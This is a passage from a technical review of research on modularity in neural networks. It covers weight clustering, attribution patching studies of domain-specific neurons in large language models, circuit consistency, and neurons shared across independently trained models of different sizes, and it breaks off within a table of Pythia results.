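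They first compared trained networks with untrained ones. MLPs with random weights had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, so a connection picked at random from a group's neurons led outside the group about 86% of the time. Trained networks typically scored lower. But training also changes the sizes of the weights, and the clustering algorithm can exploit any unevenness in them. So they also shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network and clustered the result. If the original network still scores lower than the shuffled one, the arrangement of the weights must matter as well as their sizes.

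Shuffling the seven weights of the two triangles usually puts the 0.2 inside a triangle, which raises the best n-cut from 0.065 to about 0.33. That is still fairly low because the wiring alone favours the split. The same is true of deep networks, where edges join only adjacent layers, so an algorithm can get a low n-cut by grouping whole layers together.

Pruning, which removes small weights while training continues, lowered the n-cut. Dropout also lowered it, and made networks more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Filan reports that networks trained with either technique were often more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffles. The large ImageNet classifiers reliably beat 99 out of 100 shuffles. A network that beats every shuffle is unlikely to have done so by chance, but the difference may be small.

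It is unclear whether the clusters reflect the problem being solved. MLPs that memorised random labels for images of pure noise were as clusterable as those trained on MNIST, although the noise contained no subproblems to divide up. MLPs that failed to memorise the labels were not particularly clusterable. Another experiment used images made from two different pictures, which a network might process separately, and control images made from the same picture twice. For MLPs, the different pictures increased clusterability relative to shuffled networks but not in absolute terms. Filan calls the results across datasets ambiguous and says no simple theory predicts them.

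The clusters had some functional relevance. Silencing a cluster tended to reduce accuracy more than silencing a random group of neurons of the same size in the same layers, and it was easier to find an image that activated all the neurons in a cluster than all those in a random group. But the clusters did not seem to specialise in particular classes of image. The structural result is also in some doubt. According to a 2022 account, Filan said that rerunning the experiments with a different measure of modularity showed no more modularity than chance would produce.

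### Imposing separation

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measured how much interaction remains between clusters in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. They grouped the inputs and outputs of one layer at a time and calculated the fraction of squared weight that stays within groups. With $k$ equal groups, evenly spread weights give a baseline of $1/k$. With two groups, a CIFAR-10 network scored about 0.6 and the small language model Pythia-70m scored 0.60, compared with a baseline of 0.5. With four groups, Pythia-70m scored 0.24, slightly below the baseline of 0.25. They describe the clusters as highly enmeshed.

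Even the score of 0.6 may overstate the separation. The $1/k$ baseline is correct only if the groups are equal in size, which spectral clustering doesn't guarantee. If the inputs and outputs both split 80 to 20, evenly spread weights score $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The results don't strictly contradict Filan's, since a network can be more clusterable than shuffled versions of itself while most of its weight still crosses between groups. The amount that crosses matters more than the comparison with shuffled networks to someone hoping to study one cluster in isolation.

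Golechha and colleagues then added a reward for separation to the training objective. The choice of starting clusters made no lasting difference, so they divided the neurons into equal blocks. Two passes of further training raised Pythia-70m's four-group score from 0.24 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10, the separation also made circuits smaller. When the researchers pruned everything that wasn't needed for a given label, the ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than the separated network's. The reward acted on only 1,024 of about 271,000 parameters, so removing those connections can't explain the difference.

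The blocks did not become more specialised. In the separated CIFAR-10 network, one block was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but blocks in an ordinary network also specialised in labels. In a version of the language model Gemma trained on chemistry questions, the blocks hardly specialised by topic with or without the penalty, and the separated model performed worse. An earlier workshop paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, 2024), had reported that clusters learn "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 labels. The later paper mainly supports the claim that the circuits are smaller.

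They also trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with every component fully separated. It solved the task, and its embeddings had much the same pattern of frequencies as those of ordinary networks, which suggests it had learned the same algorithm. If so, the separation of the weights depends partly on the training objective, not just the algorithm, and two networks could share a mechanism even if only one has visible modules.

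### What might select for modules

Living things are highly modular. Animals have separate hearts and livers, and cells have fairly distinct regulatory systems. Neural networks that researchers evolve on a computer by mutation and selection usually are not modular. Biologists have proposed that the difference arises because natural environments change one part at a time (called "modularly varying goals"), so an organism with separate parts can adapt by changing only one of them. If the relevant module contains a tenth of the parameters, the search for a new solution has a tenth as many dimensions.

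In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved tiny networks to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina". When the goal was always to detect patterns on both halves, the networks did not separate into clear modules. When the goal alternated every few generations between detecting patterns on both halves and detecting a pattern on either half, they reportedly evolved one module for each half and a small final part that combined the two.

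In 2022 McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery, mentored by Wentworth, began a project to turn such findings into a selection theorem. They first had to define a modular change of goal. They proposed that a change is modular if some network does well on the old goal, another does well on the new one, and the two networks differ only within a single module. The team accepted a reader's objection that any two goals would meet this definition, because networks often need only a tenth of their parameters, and one could call that tenth a module and change all of it.

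They also tried to repeat the retina experiment, and the networks were tangled under both fixed and alternating goals, across many mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. Their simpler way of choosing parents meant the replication was not exact, but they argued that a general effect should survive such changes. They tentatively suggested that repeating the same switch between goals favors networks fine-tuned to that switch, and that a tangled network can be as good at it as a modular one. They proposed switching among many random goals that share subtasks, without ever repeating a goal.

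A 2013 experiment produced modular networks on the same retina task by limiting the number of connections, without varying the goal during training. Those networks then adapted faster to a single change of goal. This suggests that modularity may arise from limits on connections and only afterwards help with adaptation. The effect of pruning on the image classifiers is consistent with this explanation.

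The team published a list of further experiments. One would train a network to recognise two digits and compute $aM_1 + bM_2$, with $a$ and $b$ changing during training. Others would penalise connections between distant neurons, add noise to the inputs, or measure modularity in progressively larger networks. Only one person was writing code for the project, and the team had not yet tried most of the experiments when they published the list. They reported early signs, in simple networks on the retina task, that modular solutions tolerate small changes to their weights better than non-modular ones do.

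The project did not produce the general theorem it was meant to. Other theorists have since derived necessary and sufficient conditions for one simple case, a linear autoencoder with non-negative neuron activity that is trained to limit its energy use. Different neurons represent different underlying variables when the combinations of values in the data are spread out enough, even if the variables are not statistically independent. Wentworth wanted this kind of result because it predicts a network's structure from its data, but ordinary language models do not satisfy its assumptions.

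### Why weights may be the wrong thing to cluster

The size of a weight is a poor guide to how much two neurons interact. If you double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. But in the graph, the neuron's edges to the previous layer become four times as heavy relative to its edges to the next layer. Rescaling therefore affects the n-cut, and enough of it can move the neuron to another cluster, even though no theory of what networks compute should depend on it.

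A connection can also have a large weight but no effect on the network's output. This happens when a neuron's bias is so negative that the neuron never activates, yet the graph includes the neuron's weights and omits its bias. Two strong connections can cancel each other out. Very weak connections caused a problem in some of Filan's networks, where a penalty on large weights left a few neurons almost disconnected. The n-cut fell to nearly zero, although the rest of the network was no more modular, and the researchers retrained those networks.

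Superposition is a deeper problem because a neuron that takes part in several unrelated features may belong to several modules, and a division that puts each neuron in one module cannot represent that. The 2022 team considered defining modules as subspaces of activation space instead. This would suit transformers, whose residual stream has no natural axes, but it requires a way to choose the subspaces.

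### Grouping neurons by what they respond to or affect

Neurons can also be clustered by what they do instead of by their weights. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained 249 usable MNIST networks and grouped the neurons in each hidden layer using eight measures of similarity. Four were "upstream", based on how neurons respond to inputs, such as whether two neurons' activations rise and fall together. The other four were "downstream", based on how neurons affect the network's outputs or its error.

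They scored the groupings with a different measure, usually written $Q$. It is the share of edge weight within groups, minus the share expected if edges were placed at random while each node kept its total weight. For the two triangles, $Q = 6/6.2 - 0.5 \approx 0.47$. $Q$ rises with modularity, while the n-cut falls.

The upstream measures mostly produced similar groups of neurons, and so did the downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream ones. Neurons that respond to the same things therefore need not contribute to the same outputs. The mismatch also appeared in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. A claim that a network has modules is incomplete without the definition of similarity used to find them.

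Dropout sharply increased $Q$ in Lange and colleagues' experiments, although they had expected it to reduce modularity by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of groups barely changed, but neurons within a group became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could substitute for another when it was silenced. They suggest this may explain why dropout made Filan's networks more clusterable. If they are right, one of the strongest effects in Filan's work is an artefact of the training setup, and the clusters dropout produces are groups of redundant neurons rather than parts with different functions.

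McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery wanted to measure information flow instead. The obvious candidate is mutual information, the number of bits that two parts have in common, but parts can share information without exchanging any. A network might count ducks and shadows in two completely separate streams, and the counts would still be correlated because ducks cast shadows. So they proposed setting part $B$'s activity by hand, independently of the input, and measuring how part $C$ responds:

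$$I(B \to C) = \sum_{b,c} P(b)\,P(c \mid do(b))\,\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid do(b))}{P(c)}.$$

The notation $do(b)$ means that the researcher sets $B$ to the value $b$. If $B$ and $C$ each copy the same random bit from the input, they share one bit of mutual information, but this measure is zero because changing $B$ does not affect $C$. If $C$ copies the bit from $B$, the measure is one. It is closer than mutual information to what people mean by interaction. But the team had tried it only on a trivial thought experiment, and comparing every possible division of a real network this way would take far too much computation.

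Recent work on language models uses tests of function that need less compute. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for small groups of neurons that support a common computation, without specifying the behaviour in advance. It found thousands in Llama-3.1-8B, including groups for grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of held-out prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. Passing these tests is better evidence of function than a low n-cut, but about 90% of prompts had no such group. Other researchers group neurons into modules by the tasks they are used for, or train networks to contain known modules to check whether a detector finds them.

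### Does modularity change with size?

There is very little evidence on whether weight modularity rises or falls as networks grow. In Filan's experiments, ResNets were more clusterable than their shuffled versions by a much wider margin than other networks. For the other large image networks, the margin was no wider than for most small ones. Their better absolute scores probably came from their depth, which makes it easier to group whole layers. The large networks also differed from the small ones in architecture and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Golechha and colleagues studied several language models but did not measure how clusterability changes with scale within one family.

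Studies of attention heads come closer, although they do not cluster neurons by their raw weights. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) linked heads in GPT-2 that have selected communication channels between them, and found five communities with a $Q$ of 0.283. A random graph with as many heads and links would score about the same, by a standard approximation that ignores link weights. The membership of the communities is more persuasive, because all five induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, fell into one community in each of ten runs of the clustering algorithm. But those runs all used the same trained model, so they do not test whether another training seed would give the same communities.

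*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) compares graphs of attention heads in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The largest model had a broader, more distributed structure, but interactions that preserve information still formed clearer communities than those that combine it across the network. Three sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

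The experiment that McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery proposed would be more informative if it held the architecture and data fixed while varying width and depth separately, with several seeds at each size. It would also need shuffled networks at every size, because a larger network can be divided in more ways, and some of those divisions will look good by chance.

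## Groups of neurons for language and reasoning in large language models

Researchers can cluster a network's weights to get groups of neurons and then find out what each group does. They can also choose some tasks first, find the neurons that a model relies on for each, and check whether it uses the same ones for related tasks. In this second approach, a module is a set of neurons that the model uses for one family of tasks and mostly not for others. Its neurons can be in different layers and need not be strongly connected to each other. The neurons here are those in the MLP blocks between a transformer's attention layers.

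Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* to ask whether language models use separate parts for different kinds of tasks, as the human brain does. Neuroscientists have described separate brain networks for language, formal reasoning such as mathematics and logic, reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people's minds.

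### Attribution patching

One way to ablate a neuron is to replace its activation with the value it takes on a slightly different prompt. Testing every neuron this way requires a separate run of the model for each one, and the largest model in Han and colleagues' study has about 2.5 million neurons. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these ablations at once.

In a pair of prompts that tests subject-verb agreement, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is".

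1. Run the model on both prompts and record every neuron's activation at the last position before the answer.
2. Measure how strongly the model prefers the right verb. This preference, $L$, is the model's raw score for "are" minus its raw score for "is".
3. Calculate how fast $L$ changes as each activation changes. One backward pass gives this gradient for every neuron, as it does in training.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its two activations:

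$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{keys}} - z_i^{\text{key}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}.$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is $2.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, so overwriting the 3.0 with 0.5 should lower the preference for "are" by about 0.5. A neuron that responds differently to the two nouns but doesn't affect the verb has a gradient of zero, so its score is zero.

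A neuron also scores zero if it behaves identically on both prompts, even if the model could not do the task without it. For example, a neuron that detects addition might be essential to both 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, but attribution patching would miss it because the method finds only neurons whose activity differs between the two prompts. Attribution patching is therefore likely to miss general-purpose neurons, which would make different tasks look more separate than they are.

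The score is also only a linear estimate. If a neuron's gradient is near zero at the prompt, the method gives it a low score even when a full replacement would change the answer. A common refinement averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks, each with hundreds or thousands of such pairs, and tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. They kept only the pairs for which a model answered both versions correctly, and dropped a task for any model that did so on fewer than 60% of pairs. For each remaining task, they summed each neuron's scores over all the pairs and selected the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

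The overlap between two tasks was measured as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each list had 1,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 229 within a domain and 58 across domains, while two random lists would share about one. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than expected by chance, though even tasks in the same domain have mostly different neurons.

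The ablation experiment tested whether these neurons affect the answers. Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on a second task, replacing only those neurons' activations with their values on the altered version of the second task's prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

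| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All | 46 | 12.9% | 3.0% | 25.9 | 2.5 |

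The average loss of 25.9 points within a domain mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks but 380 of the 580 ordered pairs of tasks within a domain. Many of these pairs are closely related tasks, such as adding two numbers in digits and adding them in words. Weighting the four domains equally lowers the average loss to 19.1 points. For social reasoning, losses inside and outside the domain did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

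The separation is also sharpest among the highest-scoring neurons. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them for lists of the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for lists of the top 5%. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5% for one task lowered performance on tasks in other domains by 16.6 points. The size of the effect also depends on the kind of ablation. Swapping in activations from the altered prompt pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used average activations instead, the performance drop within formal reasoning in the same model shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, though it was still much larger than the drop elsewhere.

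Largely the same pairs of tasks share neurons across the six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. This is evidence for weak universality across model families, but it does not show that the models have the same neurons, because Han and colleagues compared the pattern of overlaps and did not match individual neurons between models. They also had only one training run of each model.

### What the comparison with GPT-2 supports

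Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The analysis separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times overlap across domains, and the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. They conclude that the modules depend on the model's ability to solve the tasks, and that the prompts and method alone do not produce the pattern.

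GPT-2 answered both versions of a pair correctly 77% of the time on language tasks, but only 3% to 9% of the time on the three kinds of reasoning, where guessing would give 25%. It usually preferred the same answer to both versions, which leaves little for attribution patching to find. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that this problem applies to any task a model cannot solve. The comparison is a useful check on false positives, because the reasoning prompts did not produce three clearly separate modules in a model that cannot do the reasoning. But it can't show whether learning to solve the tasks creates modules or only makes existing ones detectable.

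The comparison with GPT-2 is even weaker evidence about the effect of size. The large models have roughly 200 to 1,000 times as many parameters, but they also learned from newer and much larger datasets and had further training to follow instructions. A recent small model that can solve the tasks would be a better comparison.

The six large models show no clear trend with size either, though the pattern persists across a fivefold increase in parameters. Between the two Mistral models, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap rises from 3.5 at 24 billion parameters to 4.3 at 123 billion. Between the two Qwen models, it falls from 4.8 at 32 billion to 4.1 at 72 billion.

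### Shared words and shared answers

The neurons might reflect the topics of the prompts more than the reasoning involved, since social problems mention people and feelings while physical ones mention objects and materials. To test this, Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, and scored each grouping by its agreement with the four domains, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best of the four text measures, a separate model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39. Word counts scored 0.12, and the embeddings that Qwen2.5-32B assigns to the words before any processing scored 0.04.

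They also checked whether belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after controlling for text similarity. It did, but the effect was only 0.14 standard deviations with the sentence measure, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the others. The sentence measure, which captures meaning best, therefore explains a good part of the effect, and a better measure might explain more.

All four controls compare only the prompts. Attribution patching, however, identifies neurons that favour one answer over another at the position just before the answer. Arithmetic tasks end in numbers, while most of the grammar tasks end in one of two forms of a word, so neurons that help choose between numbers could be mistaken for neurons for arithmetic. The overlap between arithmetic and code is some evidence against this explanation, because several of the code tasks end in ordinary words such as "banana".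 A direct test would be to give social problems numerical answers and arithmetic problems verbal ones such as "the taller one".

### Is modularity a general principle?

One explanation for specialised brain regions is that active neurons use a lot of energy, so the brain benefits from using only a few for each task. Nothing in a language model's training objective penalises active neurons, so if the model develops the same divisions anyway, saving energy cannot be necessary for them. Han and colleagues propose that the divisions arise because, when the same neurons do several jobs at once, their signals interfere and learning one skill damages another. They conclude that modularity may be a general principle of how intelligent systems organise themselves.

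The argument about energy is sound but limited, and the general principle needs more support. Brains and language models are not independent examples, because the models learned from text that people wrote, and that text may reflect divisions in human thought. All six models are also transformers trained to predict the next token. And the experiments did not test whether more modular models suffer less interference or perform better.

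Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, offer a rival explanation based on the training data. They studied three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and called a neuron selective if one of four domains accounted for over 60% of its average activity. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons were selective when the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. None of the 939,008 neurons were selective when the domains were four broad groups of academic subjects, although a linear probe could identify the subject from the models' activations more than 85% of the time. They argue that selective neurons form only when the domains use different tokens in the training data. Chinese and code do, so training on each repeatedly adjusts its own set of neurons, while training on biology and physics questions, which share most of their words, adjusts the same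 ones.

This explanation fits some of Han and colleagues' results better than others. Code and arithmetic have distinctive tokens. Armstrong and colleagues also found that removing code-selective neurons lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 points more than removing random neurons did, which agrees with Han and colleagues' grouping of code with mathematics. Social and physical reasoning both use everyday English, so the explanation predicts little separation between them, and the separation was weaker there. But the grammar tasks also use everyday English, and their neurons were the most separate. The null result for academic subjects could also come from the measure, because averaging activity over a whole passage can hide a neuron that matters only when the model answers.

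Other searches for modules also disagree. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, used an algorithm that groups neurons and texts together without predefined domains, and found modules for programming, mathematics and writing in three Qwen2.5 models. But the algorithm must put every neuron in exactly one module, so it would produce separate modules for any model, and Yu and colleagues did not test the modules by ablation. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied larger architectural components of Llama models and found that groups of related skills did not match standard categories such as memory and language. Fine-tuning the components linked to a skill did not clearly improve accuracy over fine-tuning a random selection of the same size. *Tiny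 Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports a small set of neurons that stay highly active across different tasks, and attribution patching tends to leave out such neurons.

### Consistency and specificity

Part of this disagreement may come from the size of the parts that researchers compare. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this directly in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. They argue that a circuit should be consistent, meaning that most of its parts recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

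The researchers used six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts by attribution and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They measured consistency as reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared how much accuracy the model lost on a task when they ablated that task's circuit with the average loss when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks.

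Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific to their tasks. Median reuse was 88.6%, but ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. For circuits made of single neurons, median reuse fell to 3.9%, but the accuracy gap rose to 29.4 points. Features from sparse autoencoders, tested only in Gemma 2 2B, gave similar results to neurons.

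The lack of specificity among large components is partly due to the small number of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit made of 10% of these components contains about 24. The MLP blocks nearly always score highest, so the circuit includes almost all of them. Two tasks could therefore use entirely different neurons inside the same blocks and still appear to have the same circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has many more heads, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were still MLP blocks.

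The choice of attribution method also matters. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with relevance patching, which replaces the ordinary gradient with one calculated by modified rules. For the same task, the two methods' component circuits overlapped by an average of 0.23, where 1 means identical. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so component circuits depended more on the method than on the task. For neurons, the task mattered more. The two methods overlapped by only 0.16 for the same task, but the overlap between most pairs of different tasks was close to zero.

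Hanna and colleagues studied the connections between components, an intermediate level of detail, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Circuits for different grammar and vocabulary tasks had a median overlap of 0.15, hardly more than their overlap of 0.11 with circuits for reasoning and factual recall. But when the researchers kept only one task's circuit and ran the model on another task, the grammar and vocabulary circuits worked better on each other's tasks than on the reasoning and recall tasks. Circuits can evidently do similar work while sharing few connections, so low overlap alone is weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

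Li and Subramani also followed component circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B. Within the first 32 billion tokens, the components that appeared in at least 95% of examples made up 44% to 67% of an average example's circuit. For most of the rest of the main training run of about four trillion tokens, the figure was between 0% and 26%, depending on the task. The drop might mean that circuits become more tailored to individual problems as a model learns, but the model was near chance on most of these tasks for nearly all of that run. As with GPT-2, many of the circuits therefore come from a model that could not yet do the task.

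### Do the studies conflict?

In both main studies of individual neurons, ablating the neurons for one task damaged that task or related ones much more than unrelated ones. The studies' different cutoffs explain much of their apparent disagreement about how consistently a task uses the same neurons. Han and colleagues selected 0.1% of neurons per task, while Li and Subramani selected 10% per example. Reuse of 3.9% in a 10% circuit means that at least 0.39% of all the model's neurons recur in half or more of the examples, which is nearly four times as many as Han and colleagues' cutoff would select. Both results would occur if a small core of neurons recurred across problems while a much larger number varied from problem to problem.

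Whether such a core exists seems to depend on the task. In Gemma 2 2B, a 0.1% cutoff would select 240 neurons. According to Li and Subramani's counts, 348 neurons are in the top 1% for at least half of the addition problems, which is more than enough to fill the list, but only 37 are for the harder set of science questions. If the list for those questions were made by adding up scores, as Han and colleagues did, most of its neurons would be in the top 1% for fewer than half of the questions. The list could look like a module even if no single question used much of it. Most of the tasks Han and colleagues used follow fixed templates, which makes them more like addition, but Han and colleagues did not report how their neurons vary between examples.

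Averages over a task can also hide what happens in each example. In one of Li and Subramani's tasks, the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the sparse autoencoder features common to at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples.

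Model size could explain some of the remaining difference. The largest model Li and Subramani studied has 4 billion parameters, while the smallest of Han and colleagues' six main models has 24 billion. Li and Subramani acknowledge that a larger model may have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

An experiment on a single model family could decide the matter, such as Qwen2.5, which has versions spanning at least 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Researchers would find the neurons that recur across several social reasoning tasks, ablate them on a social task not used to select them, and measure how the model's preference for the right answer changes on each problem. If the neurons form a module, that preference should weaken on most problems. If they are a patchwork, it should fall sharply on a few problems and hardly change on the rest, even though the average drop could be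 the same in both cases. To show whether the result depends on size, the researchers would use only problems that every size can solve, the same cutoff throughout, and the same answer formats in every domain.

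## Neurons that recur in independently trained models

Han and colleagues found that six large models divide tasks among their neurons in similar ways, but they did not check whether a neuron in one model has a counterpart in another. A commenter on Wentworth's post proposed the simplest check, matching neurons by their responses to the same inputs. Researchers have now counted matching pairs in models with 14 million to about 30 billion parameters. This is the most direct measurement so far of how a shared structure changes with size.

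### Early matches

The idea that neurons recur across models is older than language models. *Convergent Learning* (2015) tried to match the neurons of two image networks one to one, after training the networks from different random seeds. It found some groups of neurons that had learned similar features.

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) compared eight image models that differed much more from one another. Some recognised images and others generated them, and they had learned from labels, from captions or from images alone. A typical comparison found about 50 shared concepts, including object parts, outlines and colours. The researchers called the matching units Rosetta neurons, after the Rosetta Stone. Most of the models were trained on ImageNet, so some of the concepts may be specific to that dataset. Correlation can also mislead. In a picture of a dog with its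 mouth closed over its tongue, the "tongue" neurons of two models still became active where the tongue would normally be.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one version, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others, over 100 million tokens of text. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation can be fairly high by chance, so they computed a baseline by replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them and finding the best match among the mixtures. Mixing keeps the information in the layer but destroys the individual neurons. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average.

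In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. Most of these had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a single word, some to the position in the text, and one to a comma in the previous token. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a neuron that responded to the letter itself and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it.

GPT2-small had a higher share of universal neurons, 4.2%, than the larger GPT-2 model. This is only weak evidence that the share falls as models grow, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT2-small and its share was only 1.3%. The difference between the two GPT-2 models might have had nothing to do with size. The share also changes a little during training. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that GPT2-small's share rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% three quarters of the way through.

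### Counting shared neurons at many sizes

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, measured the effect of size with a simpler matching rule:

1. Run both models on the same inputs and record the activation of every MLP neuron at every position.
2. Calculate the correlation between each neuron in model A and each neuron in model B.
3. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match.

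Suppose neuron 1 in model A correlates most strongly with neuron 7 in model B, at 0.6. If neuron 7 has a correlation of 0.8 with another neuron in A, neurons 1 and 7 do not count as a pair. Two language models may split the same text into different tokens, so the researchers compared average activations over the stretches of text between token boundaries that both models share.

The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The researchers matched them on 10 million tokens. The vision models had 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers matched three families of image recognisers (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio), each trained with a different objective, with image generators on 50,000 generated pictures. Each comparison paired models of roughly equal size from different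 families.

In both language and vision, the number of shared neurons $R$ grew as a power of the number of neurons $N$:

$$R = cN^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7.$$

If the exponent is below 1, the number of shared neurons rises as models grow, but their share of the network falls. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with fifty times as many neurons has $50^{0.6} \approx 10.5$ times as many shared ones, so their share falls by a factor of $50/10.5 \approx 4.8$. Pythia-160M shares 2,672 of its 36,864 neurons with GPT2-small, or 7.2%. If this exponent held, a model fifty times as large would have about 28,000 shared neurons, or 1.5% of its total. The share would fall by a factor of about 7 with an exponent of 0.5, and about 3 with an exponent of 0.7.

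The curves fit the data with $R^2$ around 0.99, but each is fitted to only three to six model sizes, and almost any smooth increase looks like a power law with so few points. The exponents are stronger evidence because they are similar across different pairs of families. Counting only neurons that matched in three families at once also gave exponents below 1.

The rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's best match without being very similar. When Dravid and colleagues matched two seeds of Pythia-160M, 8.6% of the neurons had a mutual best match, compared with the 1.3% that passed Gurnee and colleagues' stricter test. Most Rosetta neurons would therefore probably fail that test.

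The rule can also miss shared neurons when a model contains near-duplicates, and Gurnee and colleagues found many within a single model. If one model has five neurons for a feature and the other has two, the rule can find at most two pairs. If larger models have more duplicates, the share of matched neurons could therefore fall even if the models had just as much in common. To check how much the rule's strictness mattered, Dravid and colleagues also accepted pairs in which each neuron was among the other's several best matches. This produced more pairs but similar exponents, so duplication is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

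### What the controls rule out

Mutual best matches can arise by chance. If the correlations between two networks of $N$ neurons were independent random numbers, any given pair would have the highest value in both its row and its column with probability $1/(2N-1)$. There are $N^2$ pairs, so the expected number of matches would be

$$\frac{N^2}{2N-1} \approx \frac{N}{2}.$$

Half of all neurons would have a partner even if the networks had nothing in common. Correlations between real neurons are not independent, so researchers have to measure the chance level.

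As a control, Dravid and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks, which produced few matches and no consistent trend with size. They also took trained networks and shuffled the positions in one model's activations, so that its response to one piece of text was compared with the other model's response to a different piece. Each neuron kept its usual range of activations, but only 20 to 100 matched pairs remained, again with no trend. The low number may mean that a few neurons with extreme activations are the best match for almost all the others.

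These controls show that the matches depend on training and on what the inputs contain. Shuffling destroys strong and weak relationships alike, so the controls don't reveal how many of the pairs are only loosely similar. The random mixtures that Gurnee and colleagues used would be a stricter baseline, because they preserve the information the two models share and remove only its alignment with single neurons.

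Larger models often train on more data, so a third control separated the effect of size from the effect of training data. It compared pairs of Pythia models at five sizes, all after the same number of training tokens. The two models in each pair differed only in their random seed.

| Model | Neurons | Matches before training | After 2 billion tokens | After 52 billion | After 300 billion | Final share |
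|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 51 | 254 | 513 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 101 | 630 | 784 | 778 | 12.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 143 | 417 | 1,394 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
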